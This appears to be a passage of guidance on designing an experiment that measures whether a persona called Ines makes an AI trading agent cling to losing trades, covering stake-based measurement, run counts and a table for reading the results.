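The agent should state its probability at the start and after every round, then choose a stake between $0 and $100 for the next trade, where $0 means leaving. The stake is more informative than a yes-or-no choice to stay. With a yes-or-no choice, if the baseline already stays in 98% of runs after good results, a persona that favours staying in general can only raise the figure for bad results, which will look like clinging when it isn't. Someone who can't see the decisions should also rate whether the notes sound like Ines.

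Each combination needs many runs because the main comparison is a difference in differences. For staying rates, the margin of error on that comparison can reach 20 percentage points with 100 runs per combination, and 10 points with 400. The developer should also shuffle the order of wins and losses and reword the character description between runs.

| Result with the persona, compared with the baseline | Likely explanation |
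|---|---|
| Higher stakes after good and bad results alike | A general taste for trading |
| Higher stakes mainly after bad results, with a stated probability near 37% | Clinging in the decision |
| Higher stakes mainly after bad results, with a stated probability well above 37% | Clinging in how the agent weighs evidence, if it started at 70% |
| Lower stakes after "quit" than after "carry on" | Giving in to pressure |
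| The same stakes, with notes that sound like Ines | A stable character that doesn't affect the plan |

An agent may show more than one of these patterns. If it clings to a failing plan, the developer can add the exit rule and repeat the runs with bad results. The rule works if the agent now leaves the plan as often as the baseline does and its notes still sound like Ines.
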